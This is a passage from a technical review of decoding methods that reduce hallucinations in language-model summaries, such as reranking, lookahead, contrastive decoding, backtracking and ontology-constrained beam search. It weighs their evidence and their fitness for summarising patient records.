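Wan and colleagues could pay crowd workers to rate 200 news summaries per decoding strategy. An equivalent study of patient records would need clinicians as raters, and probably many more summaries.

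In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) compared prompts and workflows using a method that would also work for decoding strategies. They generated notes from the same 25 primary care consultations in each of 18 experiments, 450 notes in all. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers counted omissions separately and classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

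The main difficulty is that hallucinations may be rare. Asgari and colleagues found them in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. At that rate, 25 notes would contain about 11 hallucinated sentences, and a difference between 11 and 7 could easily be chance. The table gives estimates of how much text each strategy would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The estimates are based on 29 sentences per note, as in Asgari and colleagues' study, and the hours are based on the pace of Chung and colleagues' clinicians, with three people checking each statement.

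| Reduction in hallucinated sentences | Sentences per strategy | Notes per strategy | Clinicians' hours per strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 3,200 | 110 | 390 |
| By a fifth | 24,000 | 820 | 2,900 |

These are rough figures. Errors tend to cluster in certain notes, which would increase the number of summaries needed, while testing every strategy on the same records would reduce it. Longer and messier records would probably produce more errors, so fewer summaries might be enough. But a study with 25 or 50 notes per strategy would probably miss anything except a very large effect.

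The comparison of greedy and sampled summaries proposed earlier could sample at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and include beam search if the model supports it. Presacan and colleagues' results are a good reason to test a medical model alongside a general one.

The clinicians would also need shared rules for what counts as an error. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) published their rules with *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, along with annotated hallucinations that new reviewers could practise on.

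The choice of records matters as much as their number. Some should contain everything a discharge summary normally includes, and others should lack a follow-up plan or the reason for a drug. A low temperature is likely to reduce errors in doses and dates stated in the record, but probably not the number of invented follow-up appointments.

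## Decoding methods designed to keep a summary to its source

Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling choose words by probability, without checking the result against the source. Other decoding methods add such a check. Some score complete summaries, some check each word during generation, and others compare the model's predictions with and without the source. Most leave the model unchanged, so a hospital could in principle add one to a model it already runs. The evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from news articles and short questions about a passage.

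### Reranking finished summaries

Beam search with a width of 10 produces ten candidate summaries and normally returns the most probable one. **Reranking** scores all ten for faithfulness to the source and returns the one that scores best.

Ranking summaries by a single metric often improved that metric but worsened the others, so Wan and colleagues combined FactCC, DAE, QuestEval and BS-Fact into one score. They set the weights by linear regression on human judgments. With BART on XSum, reranking lowered the DAE error rate from 63.49% to 51.48%. On CNN/Daily Mail, where beam search already made few errors, the rate fell from 3.30% to 1.92%.

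Ranking summaries with a poor faithfulness score can put more unfaithful ones first. Wan and colleagues describe how Falke and colleagues (2019) reranked summaries with entailment models. Their best model increased the number of unfaithful summaries ranked first by 3%. Falke and colleagues blamed the unfamiliar type of text and the models' reliance on shortcuts such as matching words. In the invented case of the woman with pneumonia, a score that relied on matching words could easily favour "pneumonia in the left lower lobe", since all of those words are in the note.

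Reranking took 0.77 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding. The version that Wan and colleagues timed had a DAE error rate of 56.33%, so its settings probably differed from those that produced the 51.48% rate.

A reranker is also limited to the candidates it receives. Sridhar and Visser (2022) give an example in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC story reported that a 78-year-old man had died after a crash involving the tennis player Venus Williams. Ordinary beam search produced five candidate summaries, and all five said Williams had died.

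### Looking ahead before choosing a word

**Lookahead** applies the faithfulness score while the model is still writing. For each likely next token, the program has the model finish the summary, scores the finished text against the source, and then goes back to choose the token. Wan and colleagues rank the candidate tokens by

$$f(y_t) = \log P(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) + w \max_{s \in L} h(s, x)$$

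The first term is the log probability of the text so far, including the candidate token. The function $h$ is the faithfulness score of a completed summary $s$, $L$ is the set of completed summaries the program tries, and $w$ is the weight given to faithfulness. Wan and colleagues used BS-Fact for $h$ and completed each text greedily, so each candidate had only one completion.

Suppose the summary has reached "She will", and the model gives "see" a probability of 0.6 and "have" 0.4. The first leads to an invented cardiology appointment and a faithfulness score of 0.80, the second to the chest CT and a score of 0.90. With $w = 5$, and leaving out the part of the text they share, the totals are

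$$\log 0.6 + 5 \times 0.80 \approx 3.49 \qquad \log 0.4 + 5 \times 0.90 \approx 3.58$$

The program chooses "have", although "see" was more probable.

When Wan and colleagues added lookahead to beam search, human raters judged 56.5% of 200 XSum summaries fully factual, up from 43.5%. The share with major errors fell from 44.5% to 31.5%. Raters also chose the lookahead summaries as most informative more often than any others, so the method did not avoid errors by leaving out the main points.

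Sridhar and Visser's version computes the score with an entailment model. In their example, none of the new candidates included the claim that Williams had died. The average improvement was much smaller than that example suggests. On 50 news articles, four raters gave the method 3.48 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.37 for ordinary beam search.

Lookahead summaries also copied more from the article. On the 200 XSum summaries, the share rated fully factual rose by 29.89% in relative terms, while an abstractiveness score called MINT fell by 7.27%. These percentages are on different scales, so it means little that the gain was about four times the loss, as Wan and colleagues point out, but the summaries clearly did not become extracts. Giving abstractiveness a weight of 25% in $h$ restored some of the new wording and slightly reduced faithfulness.

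The larger problem is that lookahead is slow. It took 3.00 seconds per summary, almost eight times as long as greedy decoding, even though XSum summaries are only one sentence long. With $k$ candidate tokens at each step, a summary of $n$ tokens requires generating roughly $kn^2/2$ extra tokens. With five candidates, that is about 1,500 for a 25-token summary and 400,000 for a 400-token discharge summary. Computers can generate many of these in parallel, but the total computation is still large. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that lookahead took 108 hours to produce 5,000 news summaries, or about 78 seconds each.

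**Distillation** moves this extra computation to training. Wan and colleagues used lookahead to write summaries, then trained a new copy of BART on those summaries and the original references. The new model used greedy decoding and took 0.49 seconds per summary. Its DAE error rate was 58.02%, compared with 65.35% for the original model under greedy decoding and 52.50% for the lookahead model that produced its training summaries. The new model kept a little over half of lookahead's improvement.

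Repeating the distillation for five rounds, starting from reranked summaries, lowered the DAE error rate further, to 45.85%, compared with 56.33% for the first teacher. But ROUGE-L, which measures the longest word sequence shared with the reference, fell from 36.46 to 33.60.

### Comparing predictions with and without the source

**Contrastive decoding against the source** is meant to reduce errors that come from patterns the model learned in training. At each step, the program computes the next-token probabilities twice, once with the document in the input and once without it. It then favours the tokens that the document made more probable.

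Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) call their version context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence*. If $p_s(y)$ is the probability of a token with the source and $p_0(y)$ its probability without, the new probability is proportional to

$$p_s(y)\left(\frac{p_s(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 0.5 in their summarisation tests, and at 0 the method is ordinary decoding.

The invented note prescribes levofloxacin for five days. Suppose that seven-day courses are more common in the model's training data, so that "seven" is still the most probable next word even when the note is in the model's input.

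| Token | With the note | Without the note | After the contrast, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| five | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The note more than doubled the probability of "five", so the formula multiplies 0.45 by $\sqrt{0.45/0.20} = 1.5$ and gets 0.675. For "seven", it multiplies 0.55 by $\sqrt{0.55/0.80} \approx 0.83$ and gets 0.456. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the last column. Greedy decoding would have written "seven" without this adjustment, but now writes "five".

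The contrast is much less effective against an invented cardiology appointment. If the note contains no follow-up plan, "cardiologist" may be about as probable with the note as without it, which keeps the ratio near 1. The method may also fail to stop the summary from naming the wrong lung. The note mentions a nodule on the left, so including the note can raise the probability of "left" as well as "right".

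Shi and colleagues tested eight models on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and scores on FactKB, an automatic measure of factuality, rose in every case. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. But their baseline was top-p sampling at 0.9, the least faithful setting in Wan and colleagues' comparison. The contrast partly reverses the randomness of this sampling. If all tokens were equally probable without the source, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would have the same effect as lowering the temperature to about 0.67.

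The backtracking study by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added context-aware decoding to greedy decoding, using two models on three news collections, AlignScore, another automatic faithfulness score, fell in five of the six tests, and FactCC fell in all six. With Flan-T5, context-aware decoding raised AlignScore under top-p sampling, but greedy decoding alone scored higher than that combination on all three collections. Someone who now samples at a high setting might gain more by switching to greedy decoding than by adding context-aware decoding.

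### Adjusting the contrast from word to word

A contrast at every step also changes words that were already right. Van der Poel and colleagues therefore apply it only when the model is uncertain. With $H$ for the entropy of the next-token probabilities, each token's score is

$$\log p_s(y) - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\{H \ge \tau\} \cdot \log p_0(y)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{H \ge \tau\}$ is 1 when entropy reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so below the threshold the score is the ordinary log probability. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

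On XSum this made almost no difference to BART, with one factuality score rising from 0.126 to 0.128 and FactCC falling from 0.232 to 0.227. Van der Poel and colleagues did not have human raters judge the summaries. A threshold like this would also miss the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found in instruction-trained models, because entropy is low when a model assigns a wrong answer a probability above 0.95.

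Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) presented *SARA* at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It uses a small neural network to set the strength at each token. The program computes three sets of predictions: one with the full document, one with only its key sentences, and one with neither. The network sets the weight of each. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, with ROUGE and FactKB as the reward.

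SARA scored higher than context-aware decoding in 11 of 12 FactKB comparisons, which covered four models and three collections of news and how-to articles. Its average advantage was only about 0.9 points, whereas context-aware decoding beat ordinary decoding by 6.6. Much of SARA's advantage may come from the key sentences, because with the model GPT-Neo a fixed equal mix of full document and key sentences scored 84.60, close to SARA's 85.17. Without the key sentences, raising the contrast strength from 0.5 to 1 lowered GPT-Neo's score from 83.60 to 73.87.

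**Context-Fidelity Boosting** is a simpler method that, in its basic form, adds a fixed bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the source. A bonus of 1 makes such a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to tokens that do not occur there. One variant scales the bonus by how much the source changes the model's predictions, and another by how relevant each source token appears to be. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Context-Fidelity Boosting* that, with Llama 3 8B, a scaled version reached a FactKB score of 66.85 on XSum, compared with 45.77 for context-aware decoding. The difference on CNN/Daily Mail was smaller, 97.23 against 94.57. Their summarisation results do not include ordinary decoding, so the improvement over it is unknown.

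In the pneumonia note, the bonus would go to "left" as well as "right". It would also do little to stop a model from writing that a doctor had *started* lisinopril, since the drug's name gets a bonus either way. The method was weaker when a passage contradicted what the model had learned. On such questions, Mistral 7B answered 36% correctly with the basic version and 50% with context-aware decoding. An unusual treatment in a patient's note would present the same difficulty.

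### When the contrast breaks a right answer

Suppose another patient took levofloxacin for seven days after five days of coughing, and the note mentions both numbers. With the note, the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.6 and "five" 0.4, so greedy decoding would correctly write "seven". Without the note, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the contrast lowers "seven" to 0.48 and raises "five" to 0.52, so the model would wrongly write "five".

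*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a case in which a model could correctly give the date the United States normalised relations with China, January 1, 1979. When it was also given a passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978, it answered 1978, both with ordinary decoding and with three kinds of contrastive decoding. The paper's own method ignores the passage for a given token if the passage does not change the prediction much and the model is confident without it. Otherwise, the method uses the ordinary prediction with the passage, and applies a contrast only if that prediction is uncertain.

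This gave the right answer about China. It is less promising for hospital records, because a model has no prior knowledge of when a particular patient stopped lisinopril.

Two studies from late 2026 measured how often the contrast turns correct answers supported by the passage into wrong ones. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1 when passages contradicted the models' knowledge, but lowered it from 74.7 to 72.6 on ordinary passages. Tao and Agrawal's method raised the average by only 0.3 points on contradictory passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

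The study's own method generates an ordinary answer first and keeps it if its words appear in the passage. If they don't, it tries up to two replacements generated with a contrast. This raised both averages, to 72.8 and 77.0, and changed only 4 of 24,639 right answers on ordinary passages to wrong ones. It processed 71% more tokens than plain sampling, compared with 18% more for context-aware decoding. Matching words is a reasonable check for an answer such as "1971", but would not be enough for a sentence about which drug a doctor stopped and why.

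*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) keeps the contrast at every token but uses two comparison prompts, each with its own contrast strength. One replaces the passage with an unrelated one, and the other tells the model to ignore the passage. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding made 7.1% of the right answers wrong, compared with 3.7% for the new method.

The model would have got most facts in a summary right without the contrast, so making even a small share of them wrong matters. If an ordinary summary has 57 correct facts out of 60, making 7.1% of the correct ones wrong would add about four errors, while the contrast could correct three at most. The rate for summaries may well be lower, because the 7.1% comes from short answers at a strength of 1, twice what Shi and colleagues used for summaries.

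### Backing up after a doubtful word

An unsupported detail may become unavoidable a few words before it appears. Once a summary contains "She will see a", the next word has to be some kind of doctor. A decoder that can delete words can remove that phrase instead of completing it with an unsupported detail.

King and colleagues built such a decoder, PINOCCHIO, on top of beam search. It runs eight simple checks on each likely token. These test whether the model is confident, whether it is attending to similar words in the source, and whether the token is a common word such as "the". A token that passes any one check is allowed. If every likely token fails, PINOCCHIO deletes the last token of each partial summary, blocks that path and continues from there. If it backs up repeatedly and the model remains uncertain, it returns no summary.

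Human annotators rated BART's XSum summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article. The share with the top rating was 28.7% under ordinary beam search and 42.2% with PINOCCHIO. Much of the increase came from producing fewer summaries. Beam search produced 282, of which about 81 got the top rating, while PINOCCHIO produced 211, of which about 89 did. The number with some inconsistency fell from about 201 to about 122. Fluency dropped slightly, from 4.79 to 4.65.

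PINOCCHIO returned no summary for about a quarter of the full XSum test set. A missing summary may be better than a wrong one, since a doctor can see that it is missing, but a hospital would probably not accept so many. King and colleagues also had to adjust the checks by hand for each dataset, and early trials suggested that the settings for BART did not work on PEGASUS. In Sridhar and Visser's comparison, raters scored PINOCCHIO lower for faithfulness than ordinary beam search (3.21 versus 3.37).

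Correction with backtracking, by Liu and colleagues, uses fewer rules. It treats a token as doubtful if its probability is below a threshold, 0.2 for Flan-T5 and 0.3 for LLaMA. A stricter version also rejects tokens whose meaning, as measured by the model's internal representations, is too far from that of every word in the source. The program deletes a doubtful token and tries another. If no acceptable token remains, it also deletes the preceding token.

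In their illustration, the source describes life with a dog and doesn't say where the writer lives. Greedy decoding starts with "I live in" and has to add a place, so it writes "New York". No place has a probability above 0.2, so the program backs up to "I live" and continues with "with my dog".

The same could happen with the invented appointment. If ten clinics are equally likely after "She will see a", each has a probability of 0.1, which is below the threshold. The program can then go back to "She will" and find the chest CT. But if the model gives cardiology a probability of 0.4, the basic version accepts the appointment.

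With greedy decoding on the news collection Newsroom, backtracking raised Flan-T5's AlignScore from 0.765 to 0.821, and the stricter version raised it to 0.865. Lookahead at every token reached 0.816 and took more than ten times as long. The stricter version raised LLaMA's score less, from 0.701 to 0.729. Liu and colleagues say LLaMA's summaries were more faithful overall, which left less to correct.

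The stricter version also encourages copying. In one football story, it changed "Scunthorpe United" to "Scunthorpe" because the article used only the short name. In a clinical summary, the same rule might reject a generic drug name when the record uses the brand name.

### Checking support at every token

*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to judge the unfinished summary directly. Lookahead has to finish each summary before scoring it because ordinary entailment models are designed for complete sentences. Scoring a finished summary can also be misleading. For example, "She took levofloxacin for" is a sound beginning, but lookahead may penalise it if the model invents an appointment in its trial completion.

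Harary and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on unfinished summaries. It estimates the probability $p$ that the source supports the text so far, meaning that some sensible completion would still be faithful. If adding a token brings $p$ below 0.5, the program changes that token's score $\ell$ to

$$\ell + \lambda \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is below 0.5, the logarithm is negative, so the token becomes less likely. At $p = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, its odds relative to the other tokens fall to a ninth of their original value. Tokens with a $p$ of 0.5 or more keep their original score. The program applies the penalty before it chooses the token, so it does not need to delete anything afterwards.

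Harary and colleagues compared their method with ordinary decoding, lookahead and context-aware decoding on 2,500 articles from each collection. These results are for a Llama summariser with 1 billion parameters. They used a separate entailment model, MiniCheck, to check whether the article supported each summary sentence.

| Method | XSum: supported sentences | CNN/Daily Mail: supported sentences | Seconds per XSum summary |
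|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 66.7% | 71.7% | 1.74 |
| Context-aware decoding | 70.1% | 75.5% | 13.3 |
| Lookahead | 70.9% | 75.9% | 114.1 |
| PrefixNLI | 74.8% | 79.2% | 4.84 |

Both older methods helped, but PrefixNLI helped about twice as much and ran much faster. Context-aware decoding improved faithfulness here, unlike in most of Liu and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding. The two studies used different models and scores, so it is hard to tell why their results differed.

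PrefixNLI also cut the share of unsupported sentences from the largest Llama summariser tested, which has 8 billion parameters, from 18.5% to 13.0% on XSum and from 12.1% to 9.2% on CNN/Daily Mail. Time per XSum summary rose from 5.30 to 7.23 seconds. Word overlap with the reference summaries barely changed.

The checker still misses many errors, especially early in a sentence. On unfinished sentences from summaries with natural errors, its F1 score was 47.6, compared with 33.3 for a smaller version of MiniCheck. F1 combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and a perfect score is 100. In roughly the first third of a sentence, the checker scored only 27.0. Harary and colleagues trained it only on English text and tested the decoder only on news, so it may do worse on hospital notes.

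### Scores that guide and judge at once

One objection to these methods is that they improve scores on the metric they use without improving the summaries. A reranker that picks the candidate with the best DAE score out of ten will almost always lower the DAE error rate, even if the differences between the ten scores are pure noise.

This concern is fair for Wan and colleagues' reranker, because its score combined the same four metrics they used to judge faithfulness. The DAE error rate on XSum fell by 12 percentage points, but the share of summaries that human raters judged fully factual rose by only 6 points, from 87 to 99 of 200 summaries, which could be chance. The evidence for lookahead is better. Lookahead used only BS-Fact during decoding, yet the DAE error rate fell by 13 points and the number of fully factual summaries rose from 87 to 113, which is unlikely to be chance. FactCC scores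 hardly changed, though, so not every independent metric showed the improvement that the raters found.

SARA used FactKB both in its reward and to evaluate its summaries. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this by training a version with GPT-Neo without the FactKB reward. On CNN/Daily Mail, that version had a FactKB score of 84.60, compared with 85.17 for the full method and 83.60 for context-aware decoding. About a third of SARA's advantage over context-aware decoding therefore came from rewarding the metric directly. GPT-4, which was not part of the reward, also ranked the full method first for faithfulness in 53% to 60% of cases on the three collections.

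PrefixNLI avoids the most direct form of the problem by using other models as judges. GPT-4.1, the second judge, also scored PrefixNLI's summaries higher than ordinary ones. But the judges are not fully independent of the checker. GPT-4 helped create the checker's training data, and MiniCheck, the other judge, is an entailment model like the checker, so the judges may miss the same errors as the checker. Harary and colleagues did not have people rate the summaries.

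Automatic scores can also underrate a method. On CNN/Daily Mail, Sridhar and Visser's lookahead scored 0.439 on the entailment metric SummaC-Conv, below ordinary beam search at 0.524, although their raters slightly preferred lookahead across the two collections. King and colleagues found that when annotators preferred one of two XSum summaries, FactCC scores matched that preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

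The risk is greater on medical text, where these metrics are less reliable. If a metric does not distinguish "started lisinopril" from "stopped lisinopril", a reranker may choose the wrong version because it scores slightly better on something else, and evaluation with the same metric will then show an improvement.

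## Source-checking decoders tested on clinical text

Few researchers have tested a source-checking decoder on patient notes. Hartman and colleagues blocked the decoder from generating medical terms that were missing from the note. In 2024, Mehenni and Zouaq used a less rigid method, a version of beam search that scores text higher when it stays on a medical topic and shares wording with the note. Mehenni revised the method and tested it on more notes in a master's thesis from August 2025.

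### Beam search with a medical ontology

An ontology is a database of concepts and the relations between them. SNOMED CT, the ontology used in both studies, has about 375,000 medical concepts. It records, for example, that pneumonia is a kind of lung disease and that a fever is a body temperature above the normal range.

The system works through a patient's notes one concept at a time. The annotation program MedCAT tags the SNOMED CT concepts in each note. For each concept, the language model is prompted to write a short sentence on everything the note mentions about it, or "N/A" if there is nothing. The system then drops the answers about concepts that rarely matter in the type of summary it is producing, and the same model turns the rest into prose. The special decoder is used only to generate the short answers.

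The decoder uses diverse beam search to keep ten partial answers at once. Every ten tokens, it tags the concepts in the newest part of each answer and computes three scores. It doesn't do this at every token because a medical term often spans several.

Suppose the prompt asks about lung disease in the invented note about the woman with pneumonia, and two of the partial answers are:

> pneumonia in the right lower lobe of the lung

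> pneumonia in the left lower lobe of the lung

Suppose also that MedCAT tags two concepts in each answer, "pneumonia" and "lung".

The **hierarchy score** is the share of tagged concepts that are kinds of the concept in the prompt, multiplied by a weight of 3. Pneumonia is a kind of lung disease but the lung is not, so both answers score 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

The **property score** rewards concepts that the ontology links to the prompt's concept in other ways, such as the organ a disease affects. It equals 10 times the number of matches, divided by the product of the number of tagged concepts and the number of linked concepts. If "lung" is the only linked concept, both answers have one match and two tagged concepts, so each scores 10 × 1/(2 × 1) = 5. The full formula also adds a small bonus for word pairs shared with the ontology's description, but that bonus is zero here.

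The **similarity score** is ROUGE-2, the overlap in word pairs between the answer and the note, also multiplied by 10. Each answer has eight word pairs. The note contains five of the correct answer's pairs but only four of the wrong answer's, because "left lower" never occurs in the note.

| Score | Right lower lobe | Left lower lobe |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Property | 5.0 | 5.0 |
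| Similarity | 6.25 | 5.0 |
| Total | 12.75 | 11.5 |

If these were the only two answers, the softmax function would turn the totals into 0.78 for the correct lung and 0.22 for the wrong one. In the thesis, the program then ranks the answers by a weighted average of these values and the model's own probabilities.

Only the similarity score uses the note's wording. The other two scores would be just as high if the patient had no lung disease, because the ontology describes medicine in general, not this patient. The similarity score rewards copying. It favours "stopped lisinopril", which is in the note, over "started lisinopril", but gives no credit to a correct paraphrase such as "came off lisinopril".

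The example measures overlap as a share of the answer's word pairs, but Mehenni and Zouaq don't specify which version of ROUGE-2 they used. If they measured it as a share of the note's word pairs instead, one extra match in a 300-word note would add only about 0.03 to the similarity score, and the decoder would hardly distinguish the right lung from the left.

### What the decoder contributed

Mehenni and Zouaq tested the method on notes from 400 MIMIC-III admissions, using two small models, Phi-3 (3.5 billion parameters) and Zephyr (7 billion). An entailment model estimated how well the note supported each answer for 1,000 of the short answers. The groundedness score is the average of these estimates.

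| Decoding strategy | Phi-3 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Constrained by ontology and note | 0.90 | 0.90 |

This is the study's clearest evidence about decoding, since the prompts stayed the same. Diverse beam search alone improved on greedy decoding by 0.02 for Phi-3 and 0.04 for Zephyr. The constraint added another 0.05 for Phi-3 and 0.03 for Zephyr. With 1,000 answers, differences of that size are probably not due to chance, although the paper gives no margins of error.

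The entailment model had no medical training, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that 90% of the answers were right. The decoder also rewards copying, so it may have raised the score partly by making the answers more like the notes.

Mehenni and Zouaq then used the whole system to write hospital-course summaries and measured the share of each summary's medical concepts that were missing from the notes. The adjusted score doesn't count a concept as missing if it appears in the doctor's own summary.

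| Method | Phi-3: missing | Phi-3: adjusted | Zephyr: missing | Zephyr: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole summary | 45.70% | 38.68% | 45.43% | 41.60% |
| One prompt per concept, constrained decoding | 38.47% | 33.54% | 45.00% | 41.18% |
| The same, after dropping less relevant concepts | 37.95% | 33.08% | 43.76% | 40.39% |

Phi-3 improved by almost 8 percentage points and Zephyr by less than 2. But the baseline used a single prompt instead of one per concept, so these gains could come from the decoder, the workflow or both. The paper does not test greedy decoding with a prompt per concept, which would separate the two effects.

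Zephyr's results suggest that the decoder was not the main cause of Phi-3's 7-point drop in missing concepts. Constrained decoding raised the groundedness of both models' short answers by 0.07 over greedy decoding. If it had also caused most of Phi-3's drop, Zephyr should have improved by much more than 0.43 points at the same stage. The prompts, which Mehenni and Zouaq mention they had tailored to Phi-3, are a more likely explanation.

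Even in Phi-3's best summaries, more than a third of the concepts were not found in the notes, although MedCAT probably failed to recognise some that were there. The model also writes the final prose without the decoding constraint, so it can add new errors at that stage.

No clinician reviewed any of the output. Mehenni and Zouaq call this a significant limitation.

### A larger test with a model judge

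Mehenni's thesis repeats the decoder comparison on 5,005 notes from 775 admissions, with five concepts per note. It excludes any admission with more than ten notes or a note longer than 2,048 tokens. These limits remove over 90% of the usable admissions, including the long stays that are hardest to summarise.

The four models are all versions of Llama 3, two of them specialised for medicine. The judge was Prometheus, a language model trained to evaluate text. It compared two answers at a time and chose the one that was more factually correct and better supported. Its choice sometimes depended on their order, so Mehenni ran every comparison in both orders. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named strategy won, not counting ties.

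| Model | Diverse beam vs greedy | Constrained vs greedy | Constrained vs diverse beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 58% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| medicine-Llama3 8B (medical) | 62% | 60% | 48% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 73% | 81% | 63% |

Diverse beam search beat greedy decoding with every model, even without any check against the ontology or the note. Adding the constraint that performs this check helped three of the models and slightly hurt medicine-Llama3.

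The medical models gained the most from replacing greedy decoding, which fits Presacan and colleagues' finding that medical models are more sensitive to the decoding strategy. The strategy also affected how the models compared with each other. With diverse beam search, the general-purpose Llama 3 8B won 69.5% of its comparisons with OpenBioLLM on groundedness, but it won only 52.9% when both used constrained decoding.

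However, these wins may not mean fewer hallucinations. Prometheus also judged how relevant the answers were to the concept in the prompt, and the relevance results were within one percentage point of the groundedness results for every pair of decoding strategies in the table. Mehenni suggests that relevant answers may naturally be better supported. It seems at least as likely that Prometheus was judging general quality both times. In one example from the thesis, it found both answers factually correct and chose the one it considered clearer.

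A test of each score separately, on 100 notes, adds to this doubt. The hierarchy score improved groundedness the most, although it rewards only an answer's topic, not its agreement with the note. The similarity score, which does use the note, improved relevance more than groundedness. Constrained decoding also tended to produce longer answers, which model judges are known to favour.

One answer from constrained decoding that the thesis describes as factual may be a hallucination. When asked about "disease" in a certain note, the model answered "N/A" under greedy decoding and diverse beam search, but under constrained decoding it reported a low-grade fever and "incision site infections (CDI) at right buttock and right breast". In nursing notes, "CDI" next to an incision usually stands for "clean, dry and intact", so the nurse may well have been recording that the wounds were healthy. The thesis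 does not reproduce the note, so readers can't be sure, but a clinician with access to it could have settled the question quickly.

The scoring also discourages the model from answering "N/A" when it finds nothing. That answer contains no medical concept and no word pair from the note, so it gets zero on all three scores. If a prompt asked about kidney disease in the pneumonia note, the answer "fever and cough for three days" would get the full 10 points for similarity, because all its word pairs are in the note. Mehenni acknowledges that the method does not favour abstaining. The prompts cover only concepts that MedCAT has found in the note, which limits the problem as long as the tags are right.

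The method is also slow. With five concepts per note, an average admission in the thesis requires about 32 prompts, and the method must extend and score ten partial answers for each one.

### Choosing the summary that matches the trials

A summary of several clinical trials can be wrong about the main point, whether the treatment works. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tried to prevent this by reranking. Their data covered 16,500 trials from about 2,600 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each review includes a written summary and a meta-analysis, which combines the trials' results statistically.

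The model first writes several candidate summaries with diverse beam search. A classifier, RobotReviewer, labels each trial report as showing a significant effect or not, and the majority label becomes the expected finding. RobotReviewer then labels the candidates the same way. The program returns the most probable candidate that matches the expected finding. If none matches, it returns no summary.

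DeYoung and colleagues compared the finding in each summary with the result of the meta-analysis. They report accuracy and an F1 score averaged over the two labels, so that a model cannot do well simply by always choosing the more common one. These are the results for four of their 13 models:

| Model | F1: ordinary | F1: with selection | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: with selection | No summary returned |
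|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED | 0.490 | 0.625 | 63.1% | 69.8% | 35.5% |
| PRIMERA | 0.526 | 0.617 | 64.4% | 66.3% | 28.3% |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 0.633 | 71.4% | 67.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.653 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 45.0% |

F1 rose for all 13 models, but the scores with selection cover only the summaries that the program returned. Out of 100 reviews, GPT-4 would get 64 findings right and 36 wrong without selection. With selection, it would return 55 summaries, 35 right and 20 wrong, so it withheld right and wrong summaries at about the same rate. Selection worked better with LED, cutting the wrong findings from about 37 to 19, but it also removed 18 right ones.

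RobotReviewer's errors probably explain some of this. Its labels for the human-written review summaries matched the meta-analysis only 68.6% of the time. For example, one report on childhood migraine stated that children improved twice as often on ibuprofen or acetaminophen as on a placebo, but RobotReviewer labelled it as showing no significant difference. Such errors affect both which summaries are chosen and how they are evaluated, because the same classifier is used for both.

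A better classifier would not give every review a matching candidate. In another version, DeYoung and colleagues gave the program the meta-analysis's actual result, and it still found no match for 41% of the reviews with GPT-4 and for 12% to 25% with the other models. Varied candidates helped. When the program chose from the top five texts of ordinary beam search instead, it returned fewer summaries for each of the 12 models compared.

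The models' conclusions could also change when the same trials appeared in a different order. This is a weakness in how the models process their input, and reranking can only hide it when at least one candidate is correct.

Human judges assessed the method only on film reviews, the study's second task. Two of the researchers compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which method had produced each, and preferred the selected summaries significantly more often.

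Adapting the method to a hospital stay would require a different rule for determining the expected finding. A majority vote makes sense for trials that all address the same question, but not for notes written on different days. If ten notes list lisinopril and the last one records that it was stopped, the expected finding should be that it was stopped.

### Contrastive decoding in medicine

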